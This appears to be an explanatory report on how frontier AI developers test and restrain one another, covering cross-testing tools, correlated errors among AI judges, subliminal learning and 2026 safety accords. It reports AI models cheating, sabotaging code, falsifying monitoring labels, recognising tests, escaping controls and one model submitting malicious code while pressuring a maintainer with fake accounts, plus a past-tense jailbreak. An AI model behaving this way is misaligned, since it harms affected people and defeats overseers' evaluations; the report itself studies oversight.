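Developers can test competitors' models that are already on sale without a treaty. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes several studies that include competitors' models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create situations for another model and observe how it behaves. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring and coaching whistleblowers.

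In an earlier and much larger study, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, working with Thinking Machines Lab, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between competing principles. They ran the scenarios on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. The researchers also found contradictions in the specifications that developers write to define how a model should behave.

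Studies like these cover companies that have never agreed to a cross-test, and anyone with an API account can repeat an open test and challenge the result. This gives the tested company some protection against a biased rival. But the tester has to work through the normal safeguards, and the model's owner can close the account. The tester also decides which results to publish. Public tests may become less useful over time because their scenarios can end up in the training data of later models. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, partly avoids this by generating test suites for whatever behaviour the user wants to measure.

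### How settings change a comparison

The most common form of mutual checking is the table of scores that accompanies a new model. Such a table can mislead even when every figure is accurate, because each score depends on how the model was run. Most current models can run at several effort levels, and the higher levels use more time and computing power for reasoning. Tools also affect scores. The questions that the Claude models so often refused to answer in 2025 became almost trivial for all the models once they could search the web. Extra attempts can raise scores too. If a model solves 40% of tasks on one try, and each try is independent, it will solve 78% within three.

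In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* included a table of scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The Fable 5.2 figure was for high effort, so customers who chose a cheaper setting might not see the same lead. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table then compared Anthropic's newest model with one that OpenAI had replaced. Anthropic could not have tested a model that was not yet out, but many readers will have remembered the gap without remembering when the table was published.

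An independent tester has less reason to choose flattering settings. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 and measured how often models cheated in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
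| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a rival could make Google look good or bad just by choosing which one to include. Gray Swan still had to decide what counts as cheating and how to run each model. Other reasonable choices might reorder the top three models, but would be much less likely to close the gap between those three and the bottom two.

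### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. There were signs in 2025 that this might not hold. During OpenAI's scheming tests, Opus 4 raised the possibility that it was being tested on how it made decisions under pressure. o3 identified one programming task as impossible, inferred that it was probably a trap and did not cheat. It is hard to tell from such a run whether o3 would have cheated if it had not suspected a trap.

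The problem has become much worse. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a suspicious model may behave as it otherwise would, but testers cannot assume that it will. If a model misbehaved half the time when it suspected nothing and never when it suspected a test, a 96% suspicion rate would reduce the misbehaviour seen in the test to 2% of cases.

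Running more tests helps less when the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,300 independent runs, as many as OpenAI gave each model in its scheming tests. A tester could normally be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.23%. If the tester counts only the 52 runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, that upper bound rises to about 5.6%. The model may have suspected a test in some of those 52 runs too, without writing it down.

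In a July 2026 test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model's suspicion that it was being tested therefore does not fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had really improved.

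A competitor is in some ways badly placed to write realistic tests. The most realistic ones would resemble the requests a model receives from its actual customers, and normally only the model's own developer can study those. Anthropic's researchers have measured how easily a reader can tell Petri's conversations from genuine ones, and have tried to make them more convincing by giving the testing agent resources from real deployments. A rival's unfamiliar scenarios might be harder to recognise than tests a developer has used for years, but they could also look more artificial.

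Developers can also intervene inside the network. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Testers need access to the model's internals to do this. Competitors did not get that access in the 2025 cross-testing exercise, and the agreement proposed in 2026 would not have provided it.

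## Whether similar models miss the same faults

Even an honest competitor with full access will miss faults that its own methods are bad at finding. The leading developers are similar enough for this to be a real risk, although their similarity also makes them better at testing one another.

### How similarity helps

A test written for one language model usually runs on another with little change. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths, science and programming problems to up to 67 models from 21 providers, and the reported experiments cost about $270. Staff can also reuse what they learned from testing their own models.

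A weakness found in one model also suggests where to look in another. In the 2025 cross-tests, rephrasing a forbidden question in the past tense could get both companies' models to answer it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap in ordinary mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. But a checker can use this overlap only after someone has found the weakness in one of the models.

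### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose a developer's own tests miss 20% of serious faults and a competitor's tests also miss 20%. If the misses are unrelated, both companies will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that also covers related misses. When both checkers have the same miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, it becomes

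P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Out of 1,000 faults, the developer misses 200. An independent competitor would catch 160 of those, but a similar one would catch only 80.

A third, equally similar checker would probably add very little. The correlation between each pair doesn't determine how much it would add, because all three could miss anywhere from 40 to 120 of the faults with the same pairwise figures. One of Chen's models assumes that there are some problems nobody solves and that failures on the rest are independent. That model matches the numbers here if every checker misses the same 111 or so of the 1,000 faults and each misses 10% of the others.

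| Number of checkers | Faults all of them miss if independent | Faults all of them miss at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 8 | 112 |

In this model, the third checker finds eight more faults, and adding more checkers of the same kind could never reduce the total below 111.

A more skilful checker can reduce shared misses as much as a more independent one. In the two-checker example, halving the competitor's miss rate would cut the shared misses from 120 to 80, and so would halving the correlation. Skill also mattered when Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.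 With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Similar mistakes across companies

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Researchers have mostly measured how much the errors of models overlap, not the errors of whole test suites. The two are connected because developers use models to write, run and grade many of their tests.

Kim and colleagues used three sets of data. In the largest, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The 60% figure comes from a second set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and their errors again overlapped.

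Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accuracy mattered more. For the 71-model set, the researchers' statistical analysis predicts 60% agreement on errors between two models of average accuracy from different companies. The prediction rises to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. A few similarities had no obvious explanation. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both erred, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

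Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models give the same answer to 90% of a set of ten-option questions. If each is 90% accurate, chance would produce 81% agreement, nearly all of it from both being right, and their similarity score is 0.47. If each is 50% accurate, chance would produce 28% agreement, and their similarity score is 0.86. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near-tie does not count as a firm choice.

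Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and preliminary results suggested that a different architecture might not prevent it.

Kohli (2026) extends these findings to newer models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 examples, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges under the standard formula k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. The three most similar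 pairs each consisted of models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. The format of a question can matter as much as its subject. All the models failed on ten of 79 science questions when Chen asked them without answer options, but on none when the same questions were multiple choice. Many safety tests are open-ended, so studies based on multiple choice may understate how often all models fail together.

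Some results are evidence against shared faults. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's errors, though on only 62 questions. According to *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), newer OpenAI and Google models agree more than older ones partly because they are more often correct, and they still disagree a good deal. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and attributes the agreement to flaws in the test.

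Two checkers can become more similar and still miss fewer of the same faults. If each checker's miss rate falls from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of faults that both miss falls from 12% to about 4%. But when one checker misses a fault, the chance that the other misses it too rises from 60% to 81%.

Nearly all this research concerns mistakes of fact or reasoning. Dangerous behaviour may vary more between companies' models. The cheating rates Gray Swan found ranged from under 1% to over 60%, and in the 2025 tutoring test o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to different kinds of pressure. Two developers' models could therefore make many of the same errors in mathematics but deceive people in mostly different ways.

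### AI judges and models like themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI models to grade answers in 2025, so a grader's bias can distort a cross-test directly. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had scored ten points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

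This can happen without any preference for a particular company. As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark it as correct. It will also reject correct answers to questions it would get wrong, so it tends to underrate models stronger than itself. A developer that has fallen behind would therefore struggle to grade the leader's work with its own model.

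Using another company's model as the checker reduces the bias toward accepting wrong answers but does not remove it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models were too ready to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and strong reasoning models gained most from a checker in a different family. In a comparison of 12 models from four families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from models that resembled them more closely, even across families. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links overgenerous judging to shared failures that go beyond common ancestry.

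### Traits that pass through training data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" on the rest. The student, which had started as a copy of the same underlying model, often came to prefer owls too.

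The shared starting point seemed to be essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a mathematical analysis by Cloud and colleagues. The analysis suggests that when a student begins with the teacher's original weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student can pick up the teacher's trait as a result. A model that began with different weights organises them differently, so training on the same numbers need not give it a love of owls.

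OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their own base models, so this kind of transfer should matter much less between them, though Tang and colleagues found that it can still happen. They used small open models and counted a transfer only when a student's preference exceeded that of every untreated control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increase between such models was 61 points, so strong transfer is possible but unusual.

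Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) rejects that explanation. In one of its experiments, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But other restrictions on training also strengthened the effect, as did more examples.

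A developer's own older models may pose more risk to it than a competitor's. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model learned from a judge model's scores instead of its text. When the fine-tuned judges came from the same small model as the student, the judge's trait passed to the student in 8 of 23 cases. The experiments did not establish transfer from judges in another model family. This is a reason to use a competitor's model to grade the answers that will train a new model.

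Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed between model families through answers to everyday instructions, even after filters had removed obvious references to it. People and AI judges could often still find traces of it in the answers. A model trained on answers from a rival company's model might therefore pick up some of that model's faults from their content.

### Making a second checker more independent

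Changing the prompt is not enough to make checkers independent. Kohli found that asking the nine judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. A checker can be more independent if it starts from different data, such as customer complaints or records of real accidents, which may contain faults that no developer thought to test for.

A different method can also expose errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues give each model opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without an answer key. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and this method could prove at least 11% false without a key. It cannot catch models that consistently get the comparison backwards.

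Human examiners seem considerably more independent. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators supply about twice as many effective votes as the AI panel. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on diagnosing why pupils made mistakes in maths lessons. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. A majority vote among the three agreed with the experts no more than the best single model did.

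A less skilled examiner can catch more of the faults a developer misses than a rival developer can, if the examiner's misses overlap less with the developer's. Suppose human reviewers miss 40% of faults, twice as many as the competitor in the earlier example, but their misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the developer's. Together, the developer and the reviewers would miss about 100 faults in 1,000, compared with 120 for the developer and the competitor. A reviewer who finds a real fault cannot be outvoted, as a judge on a voting panel can, but adding reviewers also means more false alarms to investigate.

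When Gorbett and colleagues read models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, since the models' errors were at least as correlated as before. A rival with access to a model's weights may therefore check the model more accurately without being any more independent.

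### Whether new developers add variety

Adding developers would help most if their models made different mistakes from the existing ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Adding another company's model therefore helped more than adding another prompt for the same model, but the 21 judges together were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

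Distillation can make a newcomer's model resemble an established one. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from eight providers on customer-service tasks, focusing on habits the tasks did not require, such as looking up a customer by email before trying a name and postcode. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's optional tool choices 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did. GPT-5 matched Sonnet's choices 71.3% of the time.

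To see whether distillation could produce such a pattern, the researchers trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude at work. Its overall similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to an unrelated DeepSeek model fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The experiment makes it a plausible explanation that Moonshot distilled Claude, but does not prove it. Learning from several companies' models might not restore much variety, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different developers' models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

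Other newcomers look more distinctive. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one setting of ByteDance's Doubao matched Claude's optional choices less often than GPT-5 did. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which covers older models, reports heavy distillation in most but lists Doubao, Claude and Gemini as exceptions.

The number of companies is a poor guide to how much variety they provide. Removing either DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large 3 from Kohli's panel slightly increased its effective number of votes, while removing Meta's Llama 4 Scout reduced it most. An auditor could choose checkers by trying them on problems with known answers. A suitable measure, from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), is how often two models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least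 one of them is wrong.

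## Whether competitors have held one another back

Finding a rival's fault counts as restraint only if it leads a developer to delay, limit or change a model. AI companies have promised since 2018 to hold back for one another's sake, though they have attached more conditions to those promises as competition has grown. Developers slowed or delayed some models in 2026, but their own tests, accidents and staff explain those decisions better than anything a competitor did.

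### Three early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This is probably the most generous promise that one AI developer has made to another. The charter gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI itself would estimate those odds and decide whether the other project shared its values.

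Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic. The two companies came closest to joining forces in November 2023, when OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger days after dismissing Altman. The board was trying to solve a leadership crisis rather than honour OpenAI's charter, and the talks did not lead to a merger.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

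Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework. In 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline and finished it that August. But outsiders can't tell whether the promise not to deploy has ever kept a company from releasing a model, because each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and can revise both. The signatories also did not commit to policing one another.

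In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A company that discovers a new way to extract weapons advice from its model can therefore warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness. But the recipients do not have to act on a warning, and outsiders rarely learn what members have shared.

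The companies' best-known use of the Forum's channel is to protect their own property. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs that Chinese competitors were distilling their models. So the leaders can cooperate quickly against an outsider who threatens all of them. There is no comparable public example of a member holding back a model because another member warned it.

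### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The three leaders' safety frameworks each include commitments that depend on what competitors do, and most of the conditions make those commitments easier to relax.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in the same area if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of dangers the framework tracks.

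The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since one company's precautions do little if others skip them. Google DeepMind's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers do something similar. The framework does not include tests like OpenAI's for deciding when that condition applies.

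Anthropic has changed the most. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The policy still committed Anthropic to pausing if its own safeguards were not ready, until a February 2026 rewrite removed that unilateral promise. According to TIME, Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

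A conditional clause can support restraint or end it, depending on what rivals have already done. Suppose a capable model without safeguards would give attackers a 2% chance each year of causing a biological disaster, and good safeguards would reduce this to 0.1%. While no rival has released such a model, a developer that drops its safeguards adds 1.9 percentage points of risk and cannot use the clause to justify doing so. Once a careless rival has released one, attackers can already use it, so dropping the safeguards on a second model might raise the yearly risk only from 2% to 2.2%. The developer could then argue that this is not a meaningful increase.

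OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival is a weaker limit than it seems. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI and another cautious developer might both be at 90 when a third company releases a model at 20. Assuming the other cautious developer had made the same promise, both could drop to 21 without breaking it, and the least careful company would have set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but each developer would decide for itself whether it met that condition.

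The clause can also encourage restraint. A company that wants OpenAI to keep its safeguards has a reason to keep its own and to let someone verify them. OpenAI in turn has a reason to test a rival's model before concluding that the safeguards are missing. But this threat differs from the one in the repeated game described earlier, where developers punish a cheat by going back to racing, which costs the cheat money. When a developer punishes a careless rival by weakening its own safeguards, much of the harm falls on the public.

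Anthropic held back its first model until after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. It trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and publicly available ones had narrowed.

There is also direct evidence that rivals have sped each other up. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure.

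### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme in which a failed test at one company would slow all developers down. Developers would run agreed evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, which might include further training, deployment or the publication of related research.

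The other developers then receive a notice that someone has found a dangerous capability, and they pause related work too, even if their own models have not failed any tests. The notice has to be specific enough for them to know which of their projects are related, but too much detail could teach a reader how to produce the capability or reveal how the first company trained its model.

During the pause, developers study what the model can do and put precautions in place. They may resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds, and the process starts again whenever another model fails. A fixed three-month pause would be simpler, but it could end before anyone had solved the problem or last much longer than necessary.

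The main attraction of the scheme is that a developer loses less by being honest. A company that finds a danger and stops for three months loses three months to its competitors unless they stop too. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in how much they rely on the companies' goodwill.

| Version | How a pause starts | What keeps a developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A developer reports its own failed test and hopes others will follow | Public pressure |
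| Pausing agreement | A failed test meets conditions that the developers have written down | The agreement between them |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models and finds a failure | The agreement, with an auditor watching |
| Legal requirement | A test required by law reveals a dangerous capability | Legal penalties |

In the first two versions, developers run their own tests, so a company that would rather not pause may be tempted to test less thoroughly. A shared auditor removes much of that temptation, but a fault that its methods miss will go unnoticed at every company.

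False alarms would be a serious problem in any version of the scheme. If five developers each tested four safe models a year, with a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers would probably demand a second test before everyone stopped, which would reduce false alarms but also delay a pause when the danger was real. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see competition law as a major obstacle.

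Developers have since built parts of this scheme. Their safety frameworks contain triggers, and the Forum's agreement provides a channel for notices. The developers have not agreed that one company's failed test should stop work at the others, or settled who would decide when work could resume.

Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause together. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human help. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes them as wanting "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Such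 an option is much weaker than a trigger, because somebody still has to decide to use it.

### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a new American organisation that would test the most powerful models before the public could use them. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

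Everything more specific comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Wallstreetcn has a detailed summary in Chinese by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
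- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The third job could be the most useful for mutual restraint. The Seoul signatories each chose their own thresholds, so two companies can keep the same promise in very different ways. If a common body defined what counts as keeping that promise, a rival could point to a specific breach.

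The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, lacked the resources to do everything, and wanted the new body to add its own tests. How the two would divide the work was unclear. Membership was also undecided. The organisers did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open-weight models in the first round, but might include them once their models were capable enough. The authority would set that threshold, so its founders could decide which of their competitors had to submit to tests. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

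Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano were on a list of possible scientific advisers. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which suggests that experts with no ties to the companies are hard to find. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their lists.

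Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to set up a joint public and private body, but the plan stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

The companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that it would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

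### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls Musk's business xAI, while later reports call it SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

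Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. The September text gave no dates, but the White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the government's AI task force met the six companies. The deadlines appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

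| Commitment | 31 December 2026 | 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal oversight | Form a team to monitor model safety | |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | |
| Board oversight | | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance |

The controls respond directly to the summer's escapes. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But a company can meet every deadline before an auditor has examined anything. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, and the companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet. The companies will also probably hire their auditors before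 the planned standards authority exists to accredit any.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it but was considering whether to give it legal force. Zuckerberg described it as a start.

The accord is a weak form of mutual restraint. Each company makes its promises to the White House and then checks itself with an auditor it has chosen. The four commitments do not let Anthropic inspect OpenAI, or oblige either to stop if the other finds a danger. But none of the commitments lapses when a rival breaks its word, which makes the accord firmer than the conditional clauses in the companies' own frameworks. The shared deadlines could also create some pressure, because if five companies have named an auditor by New Year's Day, journalists will ask the sixth why it hasn't.

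Two more sets of promises followed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising to build shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the document was too weak. In early December, several developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland and commit them to a "human-centred approach" (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

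| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, with deadlines | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Paris Call for AI Safety | Signed | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Dumfries House Principles | Signed | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned; OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the details come from unnamed sources | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
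| Agreement to test each other's models | Reported talks, no announced signature | Anthropic, OpenAI |

The signed promises mostly concern what each company does internally. Nobody has signed either of the two arrangements that would let rivals examine or judge one another.

### What caused the delays of 2026

A competitor could cause a company to delay by finding and reporting a fault, holding the company to an agreement, or setting an example that the company feels it has to match. Each of these would leave different evidence.

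OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow the development of Astra, its newest model at the time, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The company had disclosed its agents' escapes only weeks earlier, and those escapes are enough to explain the decision without pressure from competitors.

Some of the pressure in September came from staff. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted a statement by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives",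 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He also discussed OpenAI's accident at length, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rival's failure had therefore helped change his mind, but nobody at OpenAI had asked Anthropic to slow down.

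Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic and urged other developers to do the same. Within hours, Altman said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, and he agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". This is the clearest case in 2026 of one leader's example influencing another, and it fits the "race to the top" that Amodei describes.

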